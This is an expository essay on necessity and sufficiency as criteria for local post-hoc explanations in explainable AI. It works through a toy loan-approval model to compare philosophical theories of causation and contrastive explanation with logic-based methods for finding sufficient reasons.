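# Necessity and Sufficiency as Criteria for Explanations in Explainable AI

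## Necessary and sufficient conditions, and the decisions they are used to explain

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of how to explain the outputs of machine-learning models to people. Many of its explanations amount to a claim of sufficiency, that some part of the input was enough to produce the output, or a claim of necessity, that the output would have been different without that part. Philosophers built theories of causation on both notions well before XAI existed. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, call them "the building blocks of all successful explanations" and criticize XAI researchers for applying them inconsistently.

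Suppose a bank uses a model to decide loan applications based on three yes-or-no features: whether the applicant has a high income, low debt, and a guarantor, someone who agrees to repay the loan if the applicant doesn't. The model approves an application if the applicant has both a high income and low debt, or has a guarantor. Applicant B has a high income, high debt and no guarantor, so the model rejects the application. B wants to know why.

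The bank can give B two good explanations. One is that high debt and the lack of a guarantor were enough for a rejection, because the model turns down everyone with those two features, whatever they earn. The other is that the application would have gone through with low debt. Both are true, but either alone is incomplete. B can't tell from the first whether to fix one feature or both, and wouldn't learn from the second that a guarantor would have worked just as well. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) similarly describes the two kinds of explanation as often incomplete but complementary.

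### One decision, explained after training

A model is a function f that takes an input x and returns a decision f(x). A question about f may concern the whole function, as when an auditor asks why the bank refuses people in general. B's question concerns a single decision. XAI researchers call an explanation of a single decision "local", and they call it "post-hoc" if it comes from a separate procedure run on the trained model.

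*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) describes local post-hoc explanation as an algorithm that takes the finished function f and an input x₀ and returns an explanation E(f, x₀). Some algorithms return a number for each feature, others an if-then rule that covers the input, and others a nearby input that gets a different decision. Post-hoc methods appeal to practitioners because they work on any model, so nobody has to give up accuracy to use a simpler one. The alternatives are to build models that people can read directly or to study the internal parts of a network, which is called mechanistic interpretability.

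In *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, Darwiche and Ji (2022) show how a computer can find both of the answers that the bank might give B when the model is a decision tree or decision graph. They call these answers "sufficient reasons" and "necessary reasons". The loan model has only three yes-or-no features, so one can check any claim about it by hand, by looking at all eight possible kinds of applicant.

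### The definitions in logic

In propositional logic, x is a sufficient condition for y when x → y ("if x, then y"), and a necessary condition for y when y → x. The arrow is the material conditional, so x → y is false only when x is true and y is false. Applied work in XAI still starts from these definitions. For example, *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) gives air as a necessary condition for human life, and being a mammal as a sufficient condition for having a spine.

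Write I for high income, D for low debt and G for a guarantor. The model is then f = (I ∧ D) ∨ G, where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". It approves five of the eight:

| High income (I) | Low debt (D) | Guarantor (G) | Decision | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | approve | applicant A |
| yes | yes | no | approve | |
| yes | no | yes | approve | |
| yes | no | no | reject | applicant B |
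| no | yes | yes | approve | |
| no | yes | no | reject | |
| no | no | yes | approve | |
| no | no | no | reject | |

A guarantor is sufficient for approval, since the model approves all four applicants who have one. It is not necessary, because the model also approves an applicant with a high income, low debt and no guarantor. High income is neither sufficient for approval, since the model rejects B, who has it, nor necessary, since the model approves two applicants without it. Lacking a guarantor is necessary for rejection, because all three rejected applicants lack one, but it is not sufficient, because the model approves one applicant without a guarantor.

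In logic, as Watson and colleagues point out, the necessity of x for y is both the converse and the inverse of its sufficiency. Sufficiency is the conditional x → y, and necessity is its converse, y → x, which swaps the two sides. A conditional is equivalent to its contrapositive, which swaps the sides and negates both, so y → x is equivalent to ¬x → ¬y, where ¬ means "not". This is the inverse of x → y, because it negates both sides and keeps their order. People usually have this form in mind when they say that y would not happen without x. Probability has no law of contraposition, so the converse and the inverse are not equivalent there.

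Contraposition also links the approvals in the table to the rejections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* cites a definition by the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, by which A is sufficient for B if the absence of A is necessary for the absence of B. In the loan model, saying that a guarantor is sufficient for approval is equivalent to saying that the lack of a guarantor is necessary for rejection.

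### Why effects do not explain their causes

This account is too neat to describe explanation well. If x is necessary for y, then y is sufficient for x. The lack of a guarantor is necessary for rejection, so rejection is sufficient for the lack of a guarantor. The inference is sound, since anyone who hears that the bank rejected an applicant can conclude that the applicant had no guarantor. But it would be absurd to say that B lacks a guarantor because the bank rejected the application.

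Philosophers and linguists have collected many cases of this kind against what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the standard theory. On this theory, the antecedent of every true conditional is a sufficient condition for the consequent, and the consequent is a necessary condition for the antecedent. The linguist James McCawley's example is "If you touch me, I'll scream." The standard theory makes my screaming a necessary condition of your touching me, although the screaming depends on the touching. In another example, a sea battle tomorrow and the truth today of the sentence "There will be a sea battle tomorrow" are each necessary and sufficient for the other, yet the sentence is true because of the battle, not the reverse.

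The usual diagnosis separates a reason why something is so from a reason to think it is so. B's lack of a guarantor is part of the reason why the model rejected B, while the rejection only gives an outsider a reason to think that B has no guarantor. We can sometimes infer each of two facts from the other even though only one of them explains the other.

The same conditional can be true whether or not its antecedent explains its consequent. Suppose it is true that "If Solange was present, it was a good seminar." Her contributions may make every seminar good, or she may rarely speak but be good at choosing which seminars to attend. Her presence explains the seminar's quality only in the first case. This kind of conditional matters most for XAI because a rule such as "if high debt and no guarantor, then reject" can fit every decision on file either because the model responds to those features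 or because they happen to accompany something else it responds to, and checking the rule against the file cannot show which.

In reply, Gilberto Gomes defends reciprocity by proposing that when A is a causally sufficient condition for B, B is a "necessary effect" of A. The truth of B is still a necessary condition for the truth of A, so a form of contraposition survives. This preserves the logic, but it requires labelling one side the cause and the other the effect, and the truth table doesn't determine which is which.

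The material conditional also causes a problem for claims about single decisions, because any two true statements materially imply each other. On the standard theory, the sun's being made of gas is therefore a necessary condition of elephants' having four legs. Similarly, if we consider only B's row of the table, high income is both necessary and sufficient for rejection, simply because B has a high income and the model rejected B. The problem disappears once the conditional has to hold over several rows. A claim of necessity or sufficiency about one decision therefore always needs a range of other cases, and whoever makes the claim should specify them.

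### Causes as parts of sufficient conditions

*Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) is the most influential attempt to define causes in terms of necessary and sufficient conditions. Suppose experts conclude that an electrical short-circuit caused a house fire. Mackie argues they mean that the short-circuit, the inflammable material nearby and the lack of a sprinkler were together sufficient for the fire, and that the other conditions in this set would not have produced it without the short-circuit. The short-circuit was not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could also have started one. Nor was it sufficient alone, since the house would not have burned without inflammable material nearby, or with a good sprinkler in the right spot. Mackie calls such a cause an INUS condition, after the initials of "an insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary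 but sufficient".

A is an INUS condition of a result P if, for some X and some Y, (A ∧ X) ∨ Y is necessary and sufficient for P, while neither A nor X is sufficient alone. Y stands for all the other ways P can come about. "Necessary part" means only that A is not redundant in the conjunction A ∧ X.

The loan model has this form, with high income as A, low debt as X and a guarantor as Y, so high income is an INUS condition of approval. The model rejects an applicant who has high debt and no guarantor, or who has low income and no guarantor. High debt is therefore an INUS condition of rejection. The lack of a guarantor belongs to both sets, which makes it necessary for rejection, but Mackie allows for such cases and still calls them INUS conditions.

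According to Mackie, saying that A caused P on a particular occasion often makes four claims: A is at least an INUS condition of P, A was present, the rest of its set was present, and no sufficient set lacking A was present. "At least" allows for factors that are sufficient or necessary by themselves, such as a guarantor for approval. All four claims hold for B's high debt. B had high debt and no guarantor, and the other set sufficient for rejection was absent because B's income is high.

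Mackie adds that such claims hold relative to a "causal field", the range of cases within which the cause has to make the difference. Someone who asks what causes influenza may be asking why some people catch it and others do not, or may take exposure to the virus for granted and ask why only some of the people exposed fall ill. In the loan model, the choice of field changes the explanation. High debt is not sufficient for rejection across all eight applicants, but it is sufficient among the four who have no guarantor. The lack of a guarantor then drops out of the explanation, since everyone in that field shares it.

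Mackie's analysis handles the short-circuit well but does not solve the problem about direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) gives the standard counterexample. Factory hooters sound in Manchester at five o'clock, and workers in London then go home. Together with suitable background conditions, the hooters are sufficient for the Londoners' leaving, so they qualify as an INUS condition of it, even though both happen because it is five o'clock.

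The same can happen at the bank. Suppose a clerk puts a red sticker on the file of every applicant without a guarantor, and the model does not use the stickers. The model now rejects exactly those applicants who have a red sticker and high debt, or a red sticker and low income. The sticker satisfies Mackie's definition even though it has no influence on any decision. Later theorists in this tradition have tried to exclude such cases by removing redundant members from the list of sufficient sets. In 2024, two of them showed that the leading theories of this kind, including their own, cannot both define causation without presupposing it and apply to the standard test cases.

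### Counterfactual dependence and intervention

Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, gave up on defining causation through regularities and started from David Hume's remark that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". When two events c and e both occurred, e depends causally on c if e would not have occurred without c. Lewis explains the "would" by comparing possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. "If c had not occurred, e would not have occurred" is true when some world that lacks both events is closer to the actual world than any world that lacks c but contains e.

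Dependence of this sort has a direction. A barometer reading depends on the air pressure, because the reading would have been higher if the pressure had been higher. But the pressure does not depend on the reading. If the reading had been higher, the barometer would most likely have been faulty and the pressure unchanged. Similarly, if the model had approved B's rejected loan application as it stood, B would still have had no guarantor, and the bank would have had a software fault. The lack of a guarantor explains the rejection and not the other way round, a difference the truth table could not express.

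In Lewis's theory, dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary. An event c causes e if a chain of events leads from c to e, each depending on the one before, so c can cause e through an intermediate step even if e would have happened anyway by some other means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, Lewis later revised the theory fairly radically because of doubts about its treatment of cases in which one cause pre-empts another.

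We can find out what a computer model would have done with a different input by changing the input and running the model again, which is more direct than comparing possible worlds. Changing the input is an intervention, which means setting a variable to a value from outside rather than observing that it has that value. The philosophical idea behind interventions is that causes are "handles or devices for manipulating effects" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causation and manipulability*, 2008).

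The red sticker shows how observation and intervention can lead to different conclusions. In the observed files, applicants with high debt and a sticker always fail, and applicants without a sticker never do, because the files without stickers belong to applicants with guarantors. But someone who peels the sticker off B's file and resubmits it gets another rejection, because nothing else about B has changed.

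Causal theorists write Y_{X=x′} for the value Y would take under an intervention that sets X to x′. *Position* (2026), which treats XAI as a branch of causal inference, computes this value in three steps: infer the unobserved background factors from what happened, set X to its new value, and recalculate Y with the background unchanged. In the loan model, the first step is unnecessary because the decision depends only on three visible features. It would be needed for a question about the world, such as whether B's income would have stayed high if B had paid off the debt.

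### Applicants B and A

The simplest use of an intervention is the but-for test, in which one changes a single factor, keeps the rest fixed, and checks whether the outcome changes. Lawyers have long relied on it. In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), a U.S. Supreme Court case about dismissals "because of" sex, Justice Gorsuch described the test as a direction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

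Applied to B, the test gives these results:

- With low debt in place of high debt, the model approves.
- With a guarantor, the model approves.
- With a low income in place of a high one, the model still rejects.

So B's high debt and missing guarantor were each necessary for the rejection, and B's income was not. An outcome can have two but-for causes. Gorsuch's example is a collision in which one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn; the accident would not have happened if either fault had been absent. In law, a defendant cannot avoid liability by pointing to another factor that also contributed. Similarly, the debt was still a but-for cause of the rejection even if the bank points out that B had no guarantor.

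The two features are also sufficient together, since the model rejects B at both values of income when the debt is high and there is no guarantor. Neither is sufficient alone, because changing the other brings an approval. For B, the bank's two answers therefore cite the same two facts, since each was necessary and together they were sufficient.

"Necessary" now has a slightly different meaning. High debt is not necessary for rejection across the whole truth table, because the model also rejects an applicant with low debt, low income and no guarantor, but it was necessary for the rejection of B, whose income is high. *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe*, a commentary on Mackie's later book, gives his phrase for this weaker notion, "necessary in the circumstances". It means that the debt and the rejection both occurred and that, in those circumstances, the rejection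 would not have occurred without the debt. The bank can truthfully tell B that the debt was necessary in this sense, but it would be wrong to announce that it refuses only people in debt.

Applicant A has a high income, low debt and a guarantor, and the model approves the loan. If A's income were lower or A's debt were higher, the guarantor would still be enough for approval. Without the guarantor, the high income and low debt would be enough. No single feature therefore passes the but-for test, but the approval clearly depends on these features, since the model would reject A if A had high debt and no guarantor.

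A's case is difficult because A qualifies twice, once through income and debt and once through the guarantor. Lewis declined to discuss cases in which two factors are equally good candidates for the cause, because he had no firm opinions about them. Mackie considers a barn full of straw that lightning and a tramp's cigarette set alight at the same place and time, and remarks that people would hesitate to say that either one caused the fire. Later writers have treated this kind of redundancy formally. Mackie's observation also applies to A: each of the two sufficient sets was redundant given the other, but A could not have got the loan without at least one of them.

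## Stating the question: why this decision rather than another

None of applicant A's features passed the but-for test, which checked only whether losing a feature would have led to a rejection. Suppose the bank now offers two kinds of loan. The model rejects the same applicants as before, gives a premium loan at a lower interest rate to applicants with all three features, and gives everyone else a standard loan. A gets a premium loan. With a lower income, more debt or no guarantor, A would have got a standard loan, so all three features pass the test when the alternative is a standard loan.

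Writers on explanation call the outcome that occurred the "fact" and the alternative the "foil". The table below adds applicant C, who has a low income, low debt and a guarantor. It lists the single changes that would turn each fact into each foil.

| Applicant | Fact | Foil | Single changes that lead to the foil |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | premium | standard | lower income, higher debt, or no guarantor |
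| A | premium | reject | none |
| B | reject | standard | lower debt, or a guarantor |
| B | reject | premium | none (B needs both) |
| C | standard | reject | no guarantor |
| C | standard | premium | higher income |

Having a guarantor explains why C got a standard loan rather than a rejection, and having a low income explains why C got a standard loan rather than a premium one, but neither explains the other contrast. *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (2024) states the general rule that causes that explain a fact relative to one foil will usually not explain it relative to another.

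McDonnell (2023), in *The Philosophy of X in XAI*, shows how an unstated foil can mislead. A bank tells a rejected applicant that their employment contract was too short, but the system would have rejected them even with a longer one because of their ethnicity. The short contract therefore doesn't explain why the system rejected the applicant rather than accepting them. Stating the foil (here, acceptance) exposes the problem, provided that someone runs the system with a longer contract.

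Testing a claim of necessity or sufficiency requires first choosing a foil, a reference distribution, and a way to replace any feature that the test "removes". The reference distribution is the set of alternative inputs over which the claim should hold, with their probabilities. A removed feature needs a replacement because a model that takes debt as an input can't run without a value for it.

### Contrast classes

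In *The Scientific Image*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1980) made the alternatives part of the question. In his example, someone who asks "Why did Adam eat the apple?" might want to know why he ate the apple rather than another fruit, or why he ate it rather than giving it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" answers only the second question.

On this account, a why-question consists of a topic P, a contrast class X and a relevance relation R. The topic is the fact to explain, and the contrast class is a set of alternatives that includes P. The relevance relation determines what sort of reason the questioner wants. For example, the answer to why blood circulates can be that the heart pumps it or that the body's tissues need oxygen, depending on whether the question is about mechanism or function. The question presupposes that P is true, that everything else in X is false, and that at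 least one relevant reason is true.

Sometimes the contrast class decides whether there is an answer. Only people with untreated syphilis get the disease paresis, and most of them never do. If a mother asks why her eldest son has it and his brothers don't, the answer is that he had untreated syphilis. But if everyone at the son's country club has also had untreated syphilis, then according to van Fraassen there is no answer to why the son, rather than another member, has paresis.

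Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon object that van Fraassen's theory either lets anything explain anything or gives up its main claim. If the questioner may choose any relevance relation, they can choose one that makes the position of the planets relevant to a loan decision. Van Fraassen does say that only scientifically relevant factors can explain, and that the context selects among them. But Kitcher and Salmon argue that any constraint strong enough to rule out arbitrary relevance relations would commit him to an objective virtue of theories beyond their fit with observation, which he wanted to avoid.

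The objection is weaker when we are explaining a model's output. Whether changing an input changes the output depends on the function, not on the questioner's interests. B can choose to ask about a standard or a premium loan, but that choice can't make the red sticker relevant to either.

### Differences between two cases

Peter Lipton's difference condition, published in 1990, requires an answer to the contrastive question "why P rather than Q?" to cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton applies this to a famine in India. A drought may explain why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, but it does not explain why India has one when other countries with a drought don't. India's lack of food reserves may explain that difference.

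Lewis had proposed a different condition, that an explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q if Q had happened. In his example, he went to Monash University rather than Oxford because Monash invited him. Lipton replies that if Oxford had also invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would still meet Lewis's condition but would no longer explain the choice. The difference condition correctly rules out the explanation in that case, because the Oxford invitation is the counterpart of the Monash one.

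A comparison of this kind holds constant everything the two cases share, including things nobody has thought to list. Lipton says it therefore offers "sufficiency on the cheap". Suppose an approved applicant also has a high income and high debt, and differs from B only in having a guarantor. Among people who share B's income and debt, lacking a guarantor is sufficient for rejection. The comparison therefore supports both a claim of necessity about B and a claim of sufficiency within a narrow range.

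Comparing B with A is harder because they differ in both debt and guarantor, and either change would have been enough for B to get a standard loan. Lipton admits that his account doesn't yet cover cases with several differences. It is also hard to apply when there is no second case to compare. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but there was no other occasion on which the mercury fell.

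Gijsbers (2011) argues in *Explanation and determination* that Lipton treats two kinds of contrast as one. "Why did Adam eat the apple rather than throw it away?" concerns alternatives that exclude each other, so explaining one outcome also explains the absence of the other. "Why did Smith rather than Jones get paresis?" is two questions, since both men could have had it. Answering it requires applying the same generalization twice, once to explain why Smith got the disease and once to explain why Jones did not.

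The distinction matters in practice because a comparison between two people may include irrelevant differences. Suppose the bank compares B with an approved applicant who has a low income, high debt and a guarantor. The two differ in both income and having a guarantor, but lowering B's income would not have helped. Lipton regards the second person as a stand-in for what we want to observe, which is the first person under other circumstances. The bank can observe this directly by changing B's own file and running the model again.

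A foil also determines what we can assume when answering. Lipton's preference for contemporary plays explains why he went to see *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he went out at all. Gijsbers argues that "Why P rather than Q?" lets us assume that one of the two happened, while the separate questions "Why P?" and "Why not Q?" do not. This is a reply to some philosophers who hold that the contrastive question just combines the other two. When no narrower foil is evident, Gijsbers reads "Why P?" as "Why P rather than not P?". So if C asks only why the loan is standard, the answer includes both the guarantor and the low income.

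### Contrast in a structural model

In 2021, the computer scientist Tim Miller formally defined contrastive explanation using a structural causal model, a set of equations describing how each variable depends on others. He builds on Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of causes. In their definition, roughly, a set of factors causes an outcome if changing those factors would have prevented it, possibly with some other variables held at their actual values, and if no smaller part of the set meets that condition.

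McAreavey and Liu (2023), in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*, restate Miller's conditions. A pair of settings of the same variables, X = x and X = x′, is a contrastive cause of a fact P and a foil Q when:

1. X = x is at least part of a cause of P in the actual situation.
2. Q did not happen.
3. Under some intervention, X = x′ is at least part of a cause of Q.
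4. Every variable in X has a different value in x′ than in x.
5. No larger pair meets the other conditions.

To explain why C got a standard loan rather than a premium one, we can compare C's situation with one in which C's income is high. C's low income and guarantor are both causes of the standard loan, because C would have got a different decision with a high income, and the model would have rejected C without the guarantor. With a high income, C gets a premium loan, and the high income, the low debt and the guarantor are each causes of it. The guarantor fails the fourth condition, Lipton's difference condition, because C has one in both situations. C's debt is also low in both, so the contrastive cause is C's having a low income rather than a high one.

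In this example the foil is an alternative outcome for the same applicant in the same situation. Miller calls this kind of contrast counterfactual, and calls a contrast between two outcomes that both happened "bi-factual", as in "Why did C get a standard loan when A got a premium one?" These two categories separate the questions that Gijsbers distinguishes.

Under Miller's definition, a contrastive cause is an explanation only relative to what the recipient considers possible beforehand, and it has to tell them something they were unsure of. McAreavey and Liu found that this requirement can give absurd results. In their example, lightning is enough to start a forest fire, and so is a dropped match if someone has also spilled benzine. The recipient knows that lightning struck, and that there was benzine if anyone dropped a match. By Miller's definition, one explanation of why there was a fire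 rather than no fire is that nobody dropped a match.

McAreavey and Liu trace the fault to an early Halpern–Pearl definition of explanation, which Halpern later replaced. They offer two new versions of Miller's definition based on later accounts, and the missing match is not an explanation under either. They prove that all three versions have the same structure if fact and foil exclude each other. Each takes an explanation of the fact and an explanation of the foil and keeps the parts that differ, so adding a foil can't fix a poor definition of explanation.

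Also in 2021, *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, by Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, applied the idea to neural networks that classify text. Such a network turns a text into a list of numbers, h, and its last layer scores each label by multiplying h by that label's weights, w. Ignoring constant terms, the score of the fact exceeds that of the foil by (w_fact − w_foil) · h. Jacovi and colleagues projected h onto the direction w_fact − w_foil, which keeps only what separates these two labels. They then removed words or concepts and measured how the two labels' relative scores changed.

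They tested the method on two tasks, deciding whether one sentence follows from another and predicting a person's occupation from a short biography. It could show which label a given part of the input was useful for, and against which alternative. This is more specific than an ordinary list of important words, but it does not test necessity, because removing a word can greatly reduce the fact's lead over the foil without changing the decision.

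### The range of other cases

Even with a foil, B's question leaves open which other applicants an explanation should cover. Van Fraassen met the same problem when he tried to say what makes one answer better than another. He proposed that a good answer shifts probability towards the topic and away from its alternatives. But once we know that the model rejected B, the probability of the rejection is 1 and no answer can raise it, so we have to set aside some of what we know. Van Fraassen conceded that neither he nor his rivals could say much about how to choose what to keep.

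In XAI, choosing a reference distribution settles this. The earlier model with two outcomes rejects a high-income applicant only if they have high debt and no guarantor. In this example, income, debt and having a guarantor are independent, half of all applicants have a high income, and half have low debt. If half of all applicants have a guarantor, the approval rate among those with a high income is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If only 5% have one, it is 1 − 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.525.

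| Share of applicants with a guarantor | Approval rate, high income | Approval rate, low income | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.525 | 0.05 | 0.475 |

High income comes closer to being sufficient for approval in the first population, but makes a bigger difference in the second. When guarantors are common, many high-income applicants would get a loan even if their income were low. An explanation that reports only the approval rate of 0.75 leaves this out. Van Fraassen makes the same objection to an earlier proposal that scored answers by how probable they made the outcome. For example, nearly everyone recovers from a cold whether or not they take vitamin C.

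The choice also affects what the bank can tell B. The model rejects 95% of applicants with high debt if guarantors are rare, but only half if half of all applicants have one. "High debt usually leads to rejection" could therefore stop being true because the bank's applicants changed, even if the model stayed the same.

Weighting all eight kinds of applicant equally describes the function well, but the people who apply may not be evenly spread across those kinds. An auditor who wants to know how the bank treats its customers should use the actual customers. B might prefer a narrower comparison. Watson and colleagues allow the reference to be a single successful applicant, all successful applicants, or only those of a similar age and income. They call the resulting distribution the "context" and measure both necessity and sufficiency relative to it.

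### What replaces a removed feature

McDonnell discusses the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a pigeon named Sophie, who pecks at all red patches and at nothing else. Suppose she pecks at a scarlet patch. Whether its being scarlet was necessary depends on what would have replaced it, since she would still have pecked at a crimson patch but not at a transparent one. In a laboratory that has only scarlet and transparent patches, the explanation "because it was scarlet" is not misleading, but elsewhere it suggests that she would not have pecked at other reds.

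Debt raises the same question when the model uses an amount instead of a yes or no. Suppose the model counts debt below $20,000 as low, and B owes $30,000. Changing B's debt to $25,000 still leads to rejection, but changing it to $10,000 leads to approval. So whether B's debt was necessary for the rejection depends on the replacement value. Counterfactual explanations, which give a nearby input that leads to a different decision, include this value.

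Tests of sufficiency keep the cited features and replace all the others. Suppose that half of all applicants have a high income, that 80% of them have low debt, and that only 20% of low-income applicants do. As before, 5% of each group have a guarantor. To test whether high income is sufficient for approval, we keep it fixed and replace debt and guarantor in one of these ways:

| Replacement for debt and guarantor | Approval rate with high income kept |
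|---|---|
| Fixed baseline: high debt, no guarantor | 0 |
| Fixed baseline: low debt, no guarantor | 1 |
| Draws from all applicants | 0.525 |
| Draws from high-income applicants only | 0.81 |

A fixed baseline needs only one run of the model, and anyone can repeat the test and get the same answer. It suits a question about a definite alternative, such as how B would have done with no debt. But the result depends heavily on the baseline, as the first two rows show. A baseline can also hide a feature that matters. If "no guarantor" is the baseline value, removing B's lack of a guarantor replaces "no" with "no", so the lack of a guarantor appears to have no effect on the rejection.

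In text, a common baseline is a special token for unknown words. Watson and colleagues found that a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative rated this token as positive. To explain why the model rated "read book forget movie" as positive, they needed a replacement that it rated as negative, and chose the word "plate". With the unknown-word token, a phrase might have stayed positive because of the replacement, so almost any word they kept could have looked sufficient.

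Drawing replacement values from the overall data avoids relying on a single baseline. It also breaks the link between the features that are kept and those that are replaced, so any change in the result comes from the model's use of the features. But it can create unrealistic applicants, such as a newly hired 18-year-old with 30 years of work experience. The model may behave erratically on such inputs because its training data contained nothing like them. This can also distort the scores that researchers use to evaluate explanations.

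Drawing the other features conditional on the kept ones avoids most of these combinations. In the example, a high-income applicant is given the debts that high-income people usually have, so the approval rate rises from 0.525 to 0.81. The second figure is better for predicting the decision from income alone. However, the conditional distribution is harder to estimate, especially when the test keeps many features and few people in the data have the same values for all of them.

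Conditional draws can also credit a feature that the model does not use. In the earlier example, a clerk puts a red sticker on the file of every applicant without a guarantor. If the test fixes only the absence of a sticker and draws the other features from files without stickers, every applicant drawn has a guarantor. The model therefore approves them all, and the missing sticker looks sufficient for approval. If the other features are drawn from all applicants instead, the approval rate is 0.43, the same as for the applicants as a whole. An auditor who wants to know which features the model responds to should therefore prefer draws from all applicants, even though some pair a missing sticker with a missing guarantor, which never happens in the bank's files.

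## Testing whether the cited features are sufficient

The strictest test of sufficiency involves checking that the model's output stays the same when the cited features are held fixed and the other features take every possible combination of values. It needs no distribution over those values. In the loan model with two outcomes, applicant A's guarantor passes this test.

Let S be a set of features of the input x. S is sufficient for the decision f(x) if

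f(x_S, z_rest) = f(x) for every possible input z,

where the features in S keep their values from x and all the others take their values from z. S is a sufficient reason if it meets this condition and no smaller subset of S does. A has two sufficient reasons, {guarantor} and {high income, low debt}. B has only one, {high debt, no guarantor}.

Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, proposed such explanations and called them "prime-implicant explanations". They translated probabilistic classifiers into decision diagrams, which a computer can query efficiently, although the translation can take exponential time. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, skipped the translation and covered any model expressible as a set of constraints. Darwiche and Hirth (2020) called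 the same explanations "sufficient reasons".

Abduction is reasoning from an observation to hypotheses that would account for it. In explaining a model's decision, the observation is the decision, the hypotheses are the input's feature values, and the model supplies the background theory. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that requiring the theory and the chosen hypotheses to entail the observation is equivalent to requiring the chosen feature values to be sufficient for the decision.

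A prime implicant is a minimal set of conditions that guarantees an outcome. If a classifier approves only applicants who have a guarantor or who have both a high income and low debt, then approval has two prime implicants. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) points out that prime implicants describe the whole classifier, while an abductive explanation must also be true of the input. For an applicant with a high income, low debt and no guarantor, the only abductive explanation of approval is the combination of high income and low debt.

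### Irrelevant conditions

A's high income and guarantor together also guarantee approval, but the income is redundant because the guarantor alone is sufficient. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) calls any set of features that guarantees the decision a "weak" abductive explanation, even if some of the features are redundant. Requiring that no smaller subset be sufficient excludes redundant features.

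Wesley Salmon argued against including irrelevant conditions in explanations in 1971, when many philosophers held that to explain an event is to deduce it from laws and particular facts. In his example, a man says he didn't become pregnant because he took his wife's birth control pills. No man who takes the pills becomes pregnant, so the deduction is valid, but the pills are irrelevant because being a man was already sufficient.

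Minimality also excludes any feature that the model ignores, provided that the test covers every combination of values, because a sufficient set containing such a feature is still sufficient without it. Suppose the bank's red sticker is an input that the model ignores. If we test only combinations that occur in the bank's files, high debt and a sticker become a second sufficient reason for B's rejection, because everyone on file with a sticker lacks a guarantor.

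### Dropping one feature at a time

Ignatiev and colleagues find a sufficient reason by starting with all the features and trying to remove them one at a time. They test each removal with a solver, a program that determines whether a set of constraints has a solution. The constraints describe the model, fix the remaining features at their actual values, and require a different decision. If there is no solution, the remaining features guarantee the decision, so the removed feature is left out. Otherwise, the solution is a counterexample, and they put the feature back.

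For applicant A, the result depends on the order:

| Order | Feature to drop | Features left | Counterexample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income first | income | debt, guarantor | none | drop |
| | debt | guarantor | none | drop |
| | guarantor | none | any rejected applicant | keep |
| Guarantor first | guarantor | income, debt | none | drop |
| | income | debt | low income, low debt, no guarantor | keep |
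| | debt | income | applicant B | keep |

The first order gives {guarantor} and the second gives {high income, low debt}. Of the six possible orders, the two that start with the guarantor give {high income, low debt} and the other four give {guarantor}. One pass is enough because a set that isn't sufficient can't become sufficient by losing more features.

The order matters even more for images. Ignatiev and colleagues trained small networks to tell two handwritten digits apart, then dropped pixels one at a time, starting from the top left corner. The explanations kept mostly the bottom of the image because the algorithm discarded the top first. They were logically correct but did little to show people why the network had recognized the digit. Dropping the pixels farthest from the centre first gave more sensible-looking explanations.

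The explanations were also long. For networks with a single hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons, they contained an average of 64% of the 784 pixels and took an average of 53 seconds to compute. On 12 smaller data sets with 9 to 32 features, explanations usually took less than a second to find but still contained about 60% of the features on average.

### Smallest by inclusion and smallest by count

Both of A's sufficient reasons are "subset-minimal", meaning that neither contains a smaller sufficient set. Only {guarantor} is "cardinally minimal" (or "cardinality-minimal"), meaning that no sufficient set has fewer features.

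Shih and colleagues give the example of a classifier that decides university admissions from four yes-or-no features: work experience, being a first-time applicant, passing the entrance exam, and good grades. For a student with all four, their table of decisions yields three sufficient reasons:

- work experience and good grades
- first-time applicant, exam and good grades
- work experience, first-time applicant and exam

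The first is the smallest by count and the easiest to read, but it leaves out the exam, which the other two include.

Dropping features one at a time doesn't guarantee a sufficient reason with the fewest features. To find one, Ignatiev and colleagues use counterexamples to narrow the search. For applicant A, the search starts with the empty set. The solver might return an applicant with a low income, low debt and no guarantor, whom the model rejects. This person differs from A in income and guarantor, so any sufficient reason must include at least one of those features. If the search then tries {high income}, the solver returns B, who differs from A in debt and guarantor, so a sufficient reason must also include at least one of those. The guarantor is the only single feature that meets both requirements, and the solver finds no counterexample to it.

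This search can take exponentially many steps. It did not finish within the 30-minute limit on 3 of the 12 small data sets, and it found no explanation for the digits in an hour. Where it succeeded, the explanations were often only modestly shorter. On a data set of 16 congressional votes, the smallest explanations averaged 3.5 votes, compared with 4.6 for explanations that were smallest by inclusion.

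### Anchors

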